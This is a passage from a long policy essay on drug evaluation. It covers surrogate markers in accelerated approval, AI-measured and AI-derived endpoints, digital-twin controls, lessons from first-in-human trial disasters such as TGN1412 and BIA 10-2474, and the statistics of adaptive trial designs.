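The FDA converted 29 of the 46 cancer approvals to full approval, but only 20 of the 46 had a proven benefit to patients, so at least nine drugs received full approval without one. In a larger group of 48 conversions, 19 were based on longer survival and 21 on progression-free survival, the time before a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. Most of the others were based on tumour shrinkage, and the FDA converted one despite a negative trial. In these cases the FDA often used one marker to confirm another. "You want to see multiple endpoints pointed in the right direction," Cliff said in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

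A drug without a proven benefit may still work. In many cancer trials, patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their tumours grow, which can hide a real gain in survival. Researchers may never find out whether the drug extends survival. Once an accelerated approval is converted to an ordinary one, the FDA can no longer demand a trial that measures survival, and the company has little reason to risk a bad result, Liu told the regulatory news service RAPS. Markers are also common outside accelerated approval. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were ordinary approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of markers, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

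Of the 39 cancer approvals that had reached a result, about half (20) had a proven benefit. A drug entering Phase 3 has about a 58% chance of approval, by Sertkaya and Berger's averages. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that cancer drugs given accelerated approval go on sale when about as much is known about them as about ordinary drugs entering Phase 3.

Late confirmatory trials have become less of a problem. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original deadlines. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late and one was almost five years late. One of the 24 concerned adagrasib, a lung cancer drug for which about 35,000 Americans may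 be eligible. The FDA has also become quicker to act on failures. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report six withdrawals of cancer approvals from 1999 to 2021 and 25 since.

### HIV drugs, imatinib, Makena and Aduhelm

The first HIV drug, AZT, won approval in 1987 after a trial in which one patient taking it died, compared with 19 on placebo. Later drugs, such as zalcitabine in 1992, won approval because they raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. These counts turned out to be a mediocre predictor of survival. In the Concorde trial of about 1,750 people with HIV but no symptoms, those who started AZT at once had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but lived no longer. Researchers then learned to measure the amount of virus in the blood, and combinations of drugs reduced it to levels too low to detect. The US death rate from HIV fell by almost half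 between 1996 and 1997.

Imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001 for chronic myeloid leukaemia, blocks the abnormal enzyme that drives the disease. In most patients blood counts returned to normal, and in many the cells with the faulty chromosome became much rarer or disappeared. In the main later trial, about 83% of the patients who started on imatinib were alive ten years later. With both imatinib and the HIV combinations, the marker measured the cause of the disease almost directly, and the drugs had a very large effect on the marker.

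The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 after a trial of 463 women who had already had a premature baby. Of those on the drug, 36% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA accepted this as a likely sign that babies would be healthier. In the confirmatory trial, which had 1,708 women and reported in 2019, the drug reduced neither early births nor illness in the babies. Premature birth was a reasonable marker because it is dangerous, but the larger trial did not reproduce the drug's apparent effect on it. Makena stayed on sale until April 2023, more than three years after the confirmatory trial reported.

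Aduhelm, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its maker, Biogen, had already run two large trials measuring memory and daily functioning, with conflicting results. The FDA's outside advisers voted against an ordinary approval. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval based on the fall in amyloid, and three of the advisers resigned. Using a marker makes sense when patients' outcomes aren't yet known, but the FDA already had those outcomes for Aduhelm and relied on the marker because the trial results were unconvincing.

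Leqembi, another antibody that removes amyloid, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval that July, after a trial showed that it slightly slowed patients' decline. Amyloid may therefore have been a reasonable marker, at least for some drugs. This doesn't show that Aduhelm worked, and whether it did will probably remain unknown, because Biogen stopped its confirmatory trial and withdrew the drug in 2024.

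HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 approvals and raised concerns about three. The government inspectors asked the FDA to define when its internal council on accelerated approval must advise on an application. The FDA did not agree, and the inspectors closed the recommendation in May 2026 without it being implemented.

### Why patients died in CAST

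People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives.

The researchers first gave each patient a drug and recorded the heartbeat. Patients entered the main comparison if the drug had suppressed their extra beats, which generally meant a fall of at least 80%. The researchers then randomly assigned 755 people to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 people on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%), although the drugs had reduced extra beats, the early marker, in both groups before the comparison began. The difference amounts to one extra death for about every 21 people treated.

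A heart attack leaves a scar, which can cause both harmless extra beats and the rhythms that kill. The drugs that suppress the extra beats do nothing to the scar. They also slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. Near a scar, a slowed signal can circle back on itself and start a fatal rhythm, a danger that counting extra beats could not reveal.

A drug's effect on survival is the sum of its effect through the marker and all its other effects. If suppressing the extra heartbeats had saved one patient in 100 while the drugs killed six in other ways, the net result would have been five extra deaths per 100, about what CAST found. A trial that measured only the marker would have detected the drugs' benefit but not the deaths they caused.

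FDA guidance cites heartbeat drugs as a warning about relying on early markers, and later drugs have had the same problem. Avastin delayed the growth of breast tumours in its first trial, but patients lived no longer, partly because more of them died from the treatment. Voxelotor, a pill for sickle cell disease, won accelerated approval in 2019 because it raised haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Pfizer withdrew it worldwide in September 2024 after seeing more pain crises and deaths in patients who took it. Nobody has established why. The drug makes haemoglobin hold oxygen more tightly, and some scientists had warned that this could leave less for the brain and other organs. Three months after the withdrawal, the FDA's guidance still listed a rise in haemoglobin as an acceptable marker for sickle cell disease.

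### How researchers validate a marker

A marker that accurately predicts which untreated patients will die may not predict what a drug will do. To validate a marker, researchers have to compare randomised trials of several drugs, looking at how much each drug changed the marker and how much it changed the outcome. If the drugs that change the marker most also help patients most, the marker is useful as a substitute for the outcome.

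Showing that a marker can replace patient outcomes can take a lot of data. For bone density, Dennis Black and colleagues pooled 23 placebo-controlled trials with about 92,000 people. They calculated how much a new drug would have to raise hip bone density within two years, compared with placebo, to make a reduction in fractures almost certain. The threshold was about 1.4% for spine fractures and 3.2% for hip fractures. With such a threshold, a two-year trial of several hundred people might replace the trials of 10,000 or more that Teslo describes.

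The threshold's reliability depends on the range of drugs used to set it. In a trial of 202 women published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the spine and 12% at the top of the thigh bone, easily enough to meet the threshold. But the women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo. Fluoride made bone denser but also more brittle. It worked differently from the drugs that made bone density look reliable, so their results did not predict its effect on fractures.

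The size of the change in a marker matters too. Sarepta, which makes the gene therapy Elevidys, also makes Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that aims to restore the missing muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level to benefit. Patients in the trials reached less than 1%, and the FDA approved the drug anyway in 2016. Its confirmatory trial is still late. In November 2025 Sarepta published results for two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, patients on them climbed stairs no better than patients on placebo.

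Few markers are as well supported by evidence as bone density. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 37 markers that the FDA accepts for diseases other than cancer and found that most lacked strong evidence from pooled trials, according to Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty*.

The FDA gives more weight to evidence from drugs in the same class, which a drug with a new mechanism doesn't have. The first such drug should therefore need a trial that measures both the marker and patient outcomes. If the marker and the outcomes agree, later drugs that work the same way can rely on the marker, though they would still need safety trials because each molecule can have its own side effects. When a disease is deadly and has no other treatment, the first drug could go on sale while its outcome trial is running, as long as the trial has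 already enrolled its patients.

Regulators approved the existing drugs for lung scarring largely because they slowed the loss of lung capacity. Rentosertib works differently from all of them, by blocking TNIK, so the time until patients' disease gets worse deserves more attention in its Phase 3 trial than it would for a third or fourth drug with a familiar mechanism.

### Markers that AI measures and markers that AI finds

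In December 2025 the FDA qualified an AI tool for use in drug trials for the first time. The tool, AIM-NASH, comes from the company PathAI and scores liver biopsies from patients with NASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists often disagree about these scores, so trials usually need several to read each biopsy. AIM-NASH proposes scores, and one pathologist accepts or rejects them. Any company can now use the tool for this purpose without justifying it again. The EMA had accepted it in March 2025.

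This is a modest step, because the FDA had already decided that inflammation and scarring were reasonable markers for NASH, and the AI only measures them more consistently. A more consistent score makes it easier to detect a drug's effect, but it doesn't make the marker better at predicting whether patients avoid liver failure. Rezdiffra, the first NASH drug that the FDA approved on these markers, did not yet have full approval in mid-2025.

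A marker discovered by AI is much riskier. Developers might train a model on scans, blood tests and medical records to predict how long people will live, and use the prediction as an endpoint. A model trained on photographs would link grey hair to fewer remaining years, and would predict a longer life for anyone who dyed their hair. Models of "biological age" based on blood proteins or chemical marks on DNA could make the same mistake, and it would be harder to notice. Larger datasets of untreated people would not fix this, because the mistake appears only when a treatment changes the marker.

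Companies could make early markers less reliable by using one model both to choose a drug and to judge it. As with predicted safety, the drug with the best score would tend to be one whose benefit the model overestimates. A company that designs a drug to improve an AI-derived marker should therefore have to show the drug's benefit on a different measure.

These markers can be tested fairly now. About a quarter of all accelerated approvals still lack a confirmatory result, so dozens of trials are under way. Developers could apply their markers to early data from these trials and publish predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. If a marker correctly predicted most of the successes and failures, including those of drugs with unfamiliar mechanisms, regulators would have reason to trust it.

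### Simulated control groups and digital twins

In a trial, a digital twin is a model's forecast of how a particular patient would do without the new treatment, based on data from before the trial began. Researchers can use these forecasts to run a randomised trial with fewer patients, or drop the control group and compare treated patients with the forecasts instead.

The first use is fairly safe. Researchers still assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, and adjust each result for what the model expected. If the forecasts have a correlation of *r* with the actual outcomes, the trial needs only

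1 − *r*²

times as many patients for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial of 400 people could shrink to 300. With a correlation of 0.3, it would still need 364. If the model is poor, its forecasts are equally poor for both groups, so the company saves fewer patients but the comparison stays fair. The EMA accepted a method of this kind from the company Unlearn in 2022, for Phase 2 and 3 trials that measure a continuous outcome such as a score.

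If a trial uses a forecast of how patients would have done without the drug instead of a control group, any error in the forecast looks like an effect of the drug. Untreated patients with scarred lungs typically lose about 200 ml of lung capacity a year, or 46 ml in 12 weeks. A model trained on such patients would probably have predicted a similar loss for the placebo group in rentosertib's Phase 2a trial. That group actually lost 20 ml, perhaps by chance or because some patients were also taking approved drugs. The forecast would therefore have made rentosertib look about 26 ml better than the comparison with real patients did. Enrolling more patients would narrow the margin of error around the result but would not reduce this bias.

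Using past patients as controls can produce a different result from a placebo-controlled trial. Ocaliva, a drug for a rare liver disease, won accelerated approval in 2016. In its confirmatory trial, patients on the drug were no less likely to die or need a transplant than those on placebo, but the drug appeared to help when researchers compared treated patients with records of untreated ones. Its maker, Intercept, argued that the trial was unreliable because people on placebo could leave and get the drug from their doctors. The FDA let Ocaliva stay on sale while it considered more data, then found further safety problems and asked Intercept to withdraw it in 2025.

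Stealth BioTherapeutics had a harder case with elamipretide, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 known patients in the United States. The drug failed in the randomised part of a small trial. Patients then kept taking it, and Stealth reported that they did better than similar patients had in the past. In 2021 the FDA did not accept this comparison and recommended a new trial. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval based on patients' knee muscle strength instead. Simulated controls are most tempting for diseases this rare, but these diseases also have the least data for building a model.

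Simulated controls are reasonable when the disease follows a predictable course and the drug's effect is very large. If nearly every untreated patient dies within a year and most treated patients survive, no plausible error in the forecast could explain the difference. For smaller effects, companies should keep a real control group, even if digital twins let them shrink it.

### The lives that early access saved

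Defenders of accelerated approval object to counting drugs, because one drug that saves thousands of people can matter more than ten that do nothing. AJMC's *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* makes this argument using a study that counted patients instead. The study estimated that about 911,000 Americans with cancer gained a total of 263,000 years of life because the drugs reached them sooner, an average of about three and a half months each. Under different assumptions, the total ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 years. The study covered 69 treatments approved from 2006 to 2022, according to *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, a page on the policy research site of Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs.

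An academic study, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), reached a broadly similar result. It covered about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, who received cancer drugs during the period of early access. It estimated that they gained 76,000 years of life in total, or about five months each. But 68% of the gain came from three of the 90 approvals, one for nivolumab in melanoma and two for lung cancer treatments that included pembrolizumab. Both drugs help the immune system attack tumours. Another 41 approvals gave no gain in survival, and four shortened lives. Only 45% of the patients took a drug for a use in which it is known to extend survival.

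Early access has saved many lives, as its defenders say. Neither estimate measures the quality of life patients lost to side effects from drugs that didn't help them. Naci and colleagues assumed no gain wherever survival data were missing, so their total may be too low. They also estimated that Medicare spent about $263,000 extra for each year of life gained, and that money might have done more good elsewhere.

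The FDA can to some extent recognise the best drugs early, which makes the gains easier to keep. People interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues said that a large effect on the marker was a sign that a drug would succeed. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* also found that cancer drugs reached a final decision sooner if they had larger benefits in their first trials or if their confirmatory trials had begun before approval. Patients may also want early approval to be selective. Craven (2026), in *Study*, reported that people with breast cancer accepted uncertainty mainly when they had no other treatment, and that many would wait for drugs proven to extend life and preserve its quality.

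The evidence would be better if every confirmatory trial had to measure survival and quality of life, and to finish enrolling before the drug went on sale. Researchers could then add up the gains from the drugs that worked and subtract the harm from those that didn't. If the total stayed clearly positive without the two or three best drugs, the FDA would have good grounds to accept markers more widely. Otherwise, it should limit accelerated approval to drugs with very large early effects, whether or not AI designed them.

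## How fast the first people can be dosed

Better markers could shorten the later phases of testing. In a first-in-human trial, researchers can save time by starting at a higher dose or by waiting less between volunteers. If the drug is dangerous, either choice will hurt more people or hurt them more badly.

### Choosing the first dose

Researchers can base the starting dose on toxicity or on the drug's effects. For the first method, they find the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals, called the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), convert it to a human dose that should produce the same exposure, and divide by a safety factor. For the second, they use tests on human and animal cells to estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in a person, called the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). The MABEL is usually much lower than the NOAEL, so it is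 the safer basis when people may react differently from animals.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) accepts both methods, but recommends that healthy volunteers normally start below the dose expected to have a pharmacological effect. Patients with a severe disease may start higher, because a tiny dose could not help them.

Volunteers then join in small groups, often with six people on the drug and two on placebo. Researchers review the earlier results before giving the next group a higher dose.

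### Waiting between people

In sentinel dosing, one person in each group takes the drug before the rest, often alongside one person on placebo. The wait before dosing the rest protects them only if it is longer than the time between taking the drug and falling ill.

Suppose a single dose causes a harm that appears after 14 days, and researchers plan to treat eight people. If they treat one person a day, all eight will have taken the drug by day 7, a week before anyone falls ill. If they treat one person every 14 days and check everyone before each new dose, only one person will have taken it. The table also shows what happens if the drug harms only one person in four:

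| Schedule | Days from first dose to last | People treated before the harm appears, if it affects everyone | Average number harmed, if it affects one in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person a day | 7 | 8 | 2.0 |
| One person, a 14-day wait, then one a day | 20 | 1 | 1.6 |
| One person every 14 days | 98 | 1 | 0.9 |

A single sentinel gives nearly all the protection against a harm that affects everyone, and adds 13 days per group. It is much less useful against a harm that most people escape, because the sentinel will probably escape it too. Spacing out all eight people would help more, but would add 91 days per group. In a trial with eight dose groups, that is two years, far more than the 6 to 12 months that HHS hopes to save before trials start. Long gaps between all the volunteers therefore make sense only when researchers have a specific reason to expect a delayed harm.

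Researchers also set stopping rules in advance, so that nobody has to decide under pressure whether a reaction is bad enough to stop dosing. In trials with healthy volunteers, the European Medicines Agency wants dosing to stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but not medically serious reactions in the same group.

### TGN1412: six people within about an hour

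TGN1412 was an antibody that directly stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell. On 13 March 2006, at a private trials unit in a London hospital, six healthy men received it and two received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions started 10 minutes apart and each lasted 3 to 6 minutes. The first severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, so at least five of the eight men had started their infusions before anyone could have felt ill.

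All six men on the drug had a cytokine storm, a flood of immune signals that causes inflammation throughout the body. Within a day their lungs and kidneys were failing, and all were in intensive care. All six survived, though two needed organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

The dose, 0.1 mg per kilogram, was one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed harmless in monkeys. According to *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses, the antibody's target is distributed differently on human and monkey immune cells. The 500-fold safety factor did not help because the monkeys' reaction differed in kind, not just in strength.

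The laboratory and animal studies met the rules of the time, but the British government's expert group concluded that they "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", according to Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*. The group made 22 recommendations, including a new approach to setting first doses. A starting dose based on the MABEL might have prevented the injuries. Waiting two hours after dosing the first man would probably have limited the injuries to one person, with almost no delay to the trial.

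### BIA 10-2474: repeated doses and a late warning

The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474 as a possible painkiller. The drug blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Companies had already developed about ten other FAAH blockers, and none had caused brain damage. The research firm Biotrial tested BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France.

Biotrial first gave single doses of 0.25 to 100 mg to groups totalling 48 people, using sentinels in each group, and the doses caused no serious harm. It then gave other groups daily doses for 10 days, with everyone in a group starting together. The groups taking 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg a day had no serious problems. The 50 mg group began on 6 January 2016.

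On the evening of the fifth day, one of the six volunteers taking the drug went to hospital in a serious condition. At eight the next morning, the other five took their sixth dose, before doctors had the results of the first volunteer's brain scan. Biotrial stopped the dosing later that day. The first volunteer died. Four others had headaches, and some also had problems with memory, balance or consciousness. Two of these four still had symptoms when they left hospital. The remaining volunteer reported no symptoms.

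France's medicines regulator, ANSM, appointed a committee of scientists to investigate. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) concluded that the drug had probably built up in the brain and attached to molecules other than its target. The committee criticised several choices:

- Animal data had suggested that people would need 10 to 40 mg to block the enzyme completely. Results from the volunteers showed that 5 mg was almost enough, but Biotrial kept its plan to go up to 100 mg.
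- The daily dose had doubled at each earlier step, then rose two and a half times, from 20 to 50 mg.
- When the 50 mg group started, the latest available measurements of the drug in volunteers' blood came from the 10 mg group. Above 20 mg, levels rose faster than the dose.

The protocol also required the trial to stop only after four of a group's eight volunteers had severe reactions. Yet the committee found that the trial followed the rules in force at the time, and that the drug did not count as high-risk under the 2007 version of the European guideline.

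The animal studies are harder to judge. Some animals given very high doses had brain damage or died, and *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a later review, reports weakness and poor coordination even at lower doses. The committee thought none of this should have ruled out a human trial, and warned that investigators looking back after an accident can nearly always find something that looks like a warning sign. But it also found that the drug was more toxic to animals than similar drugs.

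The volunteer who died was already in hospital when five others received the sixth dose, so that dose did not cause the death. But it exposed those five to a drug that might have caused a serious illness, and nobody can tell whether it worsened their injuries. Today's rule of stopping after one serious reaction would have prevented the dose only if Biotrial had accepted that the drug might be the cause, which it apparently did not at first. A safer rule would be to assume that any serious illness in a healthy volunteer comes from the drug until tests show otherwise.

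Dosing a sentinel participant first could have prevented most of the harm, but only if that person had started at least five days before the rest of the group. The usual wait of a day or two would have been too short to reveal any problem.

### Fialuridine: harm after months of treatment

Fialuridine was a drug for hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. In earlier trials, 67 patients had taken it for two to four weeks without apparent liver damage, according to *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery*. In 1993 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health began giving it to 15 patients for a planned six months, at 0.1 or 0.25 mg per kilogram a day.

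For the first eight weeks, fialuridine worked well against the virus, and patients reported few side effects. In week 13, a patient who had stopped taking it 17 days earlier went to hospital with a failing liver. The researchers stopped treatment for everyone, but patients continued to get worse. Peltz and Glenn report in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* that seven had liver failure. Five died, and the other two needed emergency transplants. The drug damages mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Human mitochondria may take it in through a protein that mouse mitochondria lack, which would explain why animal tests missed the danger.

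Doctors had seen earlier signs without recognising them. Within six months of treatment, three patients had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis, and researchers later suspected that these deaths were delayed effects of the drug. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) describes a patient from an earlier trial who had abnormal liver tests and numb feet in October 1992, when doctors believed that the patient's hepatitis was flaring up in response to treatment. Researchers need a placebo group to distinguish a drug's side effects from a disease they resemble, but the 1993 trial compared only two doses of fialuridine.

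Short trials cannot show that long treatment is safe. If two of the 15 patients had started four months before the others, there would have been about a 73% chance that at least one of them was among the seven whose livers failed. Most people with hepatitis B can wait four months for a new drug, so the delay would have been worth it.

### The revised European guideline and AI-designed molecules

The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline the year after the death in Rennes. The guideline now calls for a sentinel in every group, including those taking repeated doses. Researchers must finish reviewing one group before they treat the next, and they need permission to shorten that review. They must also set a maximum exposure and compare it with the highest level measured in any volunteer, not the average. The Rennes plan would not have met several of these requirements.

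The guideline asks companies to be more cautious when they are less certain about a drug. It doesn't mention AI, but an AI-designed molecule could meet many of its reasons for caution:

| Reason for caution | New target | New structure, familiar target |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has taken a drug that works this way | Yes | No |
| Scientists know little about what the target does in the body | Often | Rarely |
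| Animals may respond differently from people | Hard to rule out | Earlier drugs give some guidance |
| The drug may also act on other molecules | Possible | Possible, and earlier drugs give little guidance |
| Effects are long-lasting or rise steeply with dose | Depends on the molecule | Depends on the molecule |

Rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug, belongs in the middle column and zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill, in the right-hand one. A familiar target does not guarantee safety. BIA 10-2474 also had one, FAAH, but it began to block some other enzymes at only 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH. For a similar drug from Pfizer, the ratio was about 14,000. Bial had tested its drug against only a handful of other enzymes. For an AI-designed molecule with a new structure, a company should test against a much wider range before choosing the first dose. Such tests cost little compared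 with a trial and put nobody at risk.

### Whether better predictions could speed up dosing

If AI could predict toxicity reliably, researchers might start at higher doses, but this would not save much time. Biotrial took three months to test its eight single-dose groups. Starting at ten times the dose would have skipped about three doublings and saved about five weeks. It would also have been a bad idea, because the actual starting dose of 0.25 mg already blocked about half of the enzyme.

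Laboratory tests have improved since these accidents. British government scientists recreated the TGN1412 reaction in human cells, and Peltz and Glenn reproduced fialuridine's toxicity in mice with human liver cells. These results are good reasons to test new drugs on human tissue. But in both cases the researchers already knew which harm to look for, so their success is weak evidence that the same tests would reveal an unfamiliar one. An AI model trained mostly on animal results would probably have missed both dangers.

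A model's overall accuracy would also be poor evidence. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* notes that serious harm is rarely reported in studies of healthy volunteers. If one first trial in 500 went badly wrong, a model that classified every drug as safe would be right 99.8% of the time. Developers need to show that their models can identify the dangerous drugs, including ones missing from the training data. Famous accidents are a poor test for language models because their training data probably includes accounts of them.

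Language models also have trouble planning for delayed harm. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on choosing statistical designs for 617 early cancer trials. Given details from the trial documents, the models chose a suitable type of design 61% of the time on average. When they worked through the experts' decision steps one at a time, they made more mistakes about late-appearing harm than about everything else combined. Getting this step right requires comparing how long a harm takes to appear with how quickly patients join, as in the example of the eight volunteers. Four of the five models were over a year old, so newer ones may do better. The study did not test whether the models could predict toxicity.

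For now, researchers should use predictions mainly to add caution. When a model predicts a danger, they can lower the first dose or wait longer before dosing more people, with little downside. They should still dose a sentinel participant first and wait before dosing others, even when the model predicts that a drug is safe. Patients who accept more risk also need these protections, as the two deaths in the trial of the leukaemia drug SGR-2921 show.

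Companies could earn somewhat faster dosing by publishing, before a drug's first trial in people, the blood levels and effects they expect at each dose. Researchers can check those forecasts within days of treating the first volunteers. If a company's forecasts proved accurate for many drugs, including some with new targets, regulators could let it take larger steps between low doses. They would have less reason to shorten the waits, since a correct forecast of blood levels would not have revealed the damage fialuridine was doing to patients' livers.

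## How far trials can be shortened without more false approvals

Dosing the first volunteers faster saves only weeks. Phases 2 and 3 take years, so any large saving has to come from them. Shortening them can raise the risk of false approval, meaning approval of a treatment that lacks the claimed benefit. Researchers can shorten many trials without raising that risk if they fix the rules in advance. The FDA's 2026 decision to require one pivotal trial by default instead of two also saves time, but it raises the risk.

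### Looking at the results early

In an ordinary trial, researchers decide at the start how many patients to enroll and compare the groups only at the end. In an adaptive design, researchers may change the trial's course at planned points, following rules fixed in advance. The simplest change is to stop early because the drug clearly works or clearly doesn't.

Checking a trial's results repeatedly as data come in raises the chance of a false positive. Researchers usually accept a result if a useless drug would produce so large a difference, in either direction, no more than 5% of the time. If they apply this test at five evenly spaced looks and stop the first time the result passes, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. (It would be 23% if the looks were independent, but each one includes the data from those before.) In about half of these false positives, the useless drug would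 look helpful, so the risk of wrongly concluding that it works is about 7% instead of the usual 2.5%.

Statisticians solve this with group-sequential boundaries, which make each look harder to pass. The table shows two standard sets, named after the people who devised them. Each figure is the *p*-value needed to stop, meaning the chance that a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large:

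| Share of patients with results | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| **Overall chance of a false positive** | **14%** | **5%** | **5%** |

With the O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, a trial can stop very early only if the result is overwhelming, and the final test is almost as easy to pass as in an ordinary trial. The company must plan for about 3% more patients in case the trial runs to the end, but if the drug works as well as expected, the trial needs about a quarter fewer on average. Trials that use Pocock's boundaries stop sooner, but the company must plan for about 20% more patients.

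Early stopping has two other drawbacks that the boundaries don't remove. First, it tends to exaggerate a drug's benefit, because trials are more likely to stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is. If a trial with the O'Brien–Fleming boundaries has a 90% chance of detecting the drug's true effect, it can stop at the second look only if the observed effect is at least 55% larger than the true one. Statisticians can correct much of this bias afterward. Second, a shorter trial reveals less about side effects. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the body where regulators from several regions agree on common rules, says this usually limits how early researchers should look at interim results, or whether they should look at them at all.

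### Dropping treatments and shifting patients

Researchers can save more by testing several treatments in one trial. Four separate trials, each with 300 patients on a drug and 300 on placebo, need 2,400 people. One trial in which the four drugs share a placebo group needs 1,500, and fewer still if researchers drop the drugs that are doing badly.

Picking the best-performing dose brings back the problem of luck. If researchers compare three doses of a useless drug with one placebo group, the chance that at least one dose passes the 2.5% test is about 6%. They therefore need a stricter test, and the winning dose will probably look better than it is. In its draft, the FDA also warns companies not to use such a trial as a substitute for a proper study of doses in Phase 2. Choosing between two doses in a pivotal trial won't help if both are wrong.

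In response-adaptive randomisation, researchers keep all the treatments but assign more new patients to the treatments that have done best so far. This appeals to patients, who would rather get the better treatment, but it can produce false positives when the disease or its care changes during the trial.

Suppose a drug does nothing, and the death rate falls from 30% to 20% halfway through the trial because hospitals get better at treating the disease. In the first half, 500 patients take the drug and 500 take a placebo. By luck the drug looks slightly better, so researchers give it to 800 of the next 1,000 patients. By the end, 310 of the 1,300 patients on the drug have died (24%), compared with 190 of the 700 on placebo (27%). The drug seems to save lives only because a larger share of its patients joined after the death rate fell.

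Researchers can avoid this by comparing patients only with others who joined in the same period, and by changing the proportions just once or a few times. But they still lose precision. A trial that splits patients 80 to 20 needs 56% more patients to be as precise as a trial with equal groups. When there are only two groups, an even split with an early stopping rule will usually serve patients better.

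### Joining phases and borrowing old data

A seamless design combines two phases in one trial. Researchers might start with several doses, choose one at a planned point and keep enrolling patients. The final analysis includes the first patients. The company doesn't have to spend months between phases writing a new plan and signing contracts with hospitals.

Those months are sometimes useful. After rentosertib's Phase 2a trial, Insilico had to consider liver injuries, some in patients also taking nintedanib. A rule for picking the dose that gave the best lung capacity would not have taken those injuries into account. The FDA draft advises companies to limit the number of adaptations in a pivotal trial partly because a series of separate trials gives them time to reflect on each result.

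Researchers can also use data from outside the trial. In a Bayesian analysis, they start with a prior, which describes how likely different effects are given what they already know, and update it as results come in. The prior can include data on patients from earlier trials, which statisticians call borrowing. FDA officials think Bayesian methods may be especially useful in trials for rare diseases and in children, where few patients are available to enroll.

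Borrowing placebo patients from earlier trials works well if they resemble the new patients. Suppose 30 of 100 patients on placebo recovered in an earlier trial. In the new trial, 100 patients take the drug and only 50 take a placebo, and researchers add the 100 old patients to the placebo group. But care has improved, so 40% of patients now recover without the drug. The recovery rate in the combined placebo group will be about 33%, and a useless drug will look nearly 7 percentage points better than placebo. Its chance of passing the usual test rises from 2.5% to about 15%. Some Bayesian models give old data less weight when they differ from new data, but 50 new patients are too few to reliably detect a difference this large.

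Repeated looks at the data also raise the risk of a false positive when researchers use Bayesian methods. If they start with a prior that favours no particular effect and stop when the probability that the drug works passes 97.5%, they are in effect applying the ordinary test. Five looks would again give a useless drug about a 7% chance of success. For complicated designs, researchers estimate the error rate by simulating thousands of trials of a drug that does nothing and counting how many succeed.

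### RECOVERY, REMAP-CAP and I-SPY 2

The RECOVERY trial in Britain is probably the best example of a fast trial that produced a reliable result. Its researchers enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after drafting the plan. They assigned people in hospital with Covid-19 to usual care, either alone or with one of several existing drugs. By 8 June they had enough patients to judge dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and announced the result eight days later. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients on dexamethasone had died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 on usual care alone.

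Dexamethasone helped the sickest patients most. Among those on ventilators, it cut the death rate from 41.4% to 29.3%, or about one life saved for every eight people treated. Among patients who needed no oxygen, 17.8% died on the drug and 14.0% on usual care. That difference could be due to chance, but it gave doctors a reason not to prescribe the drug to everyone, and a small trial would have missed it.

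In the same month, RECOVERY's researchers stopped testing hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors had been prescribing. Of the patients who took it, 27.0% died, compared with 25.0% of those on usual care.

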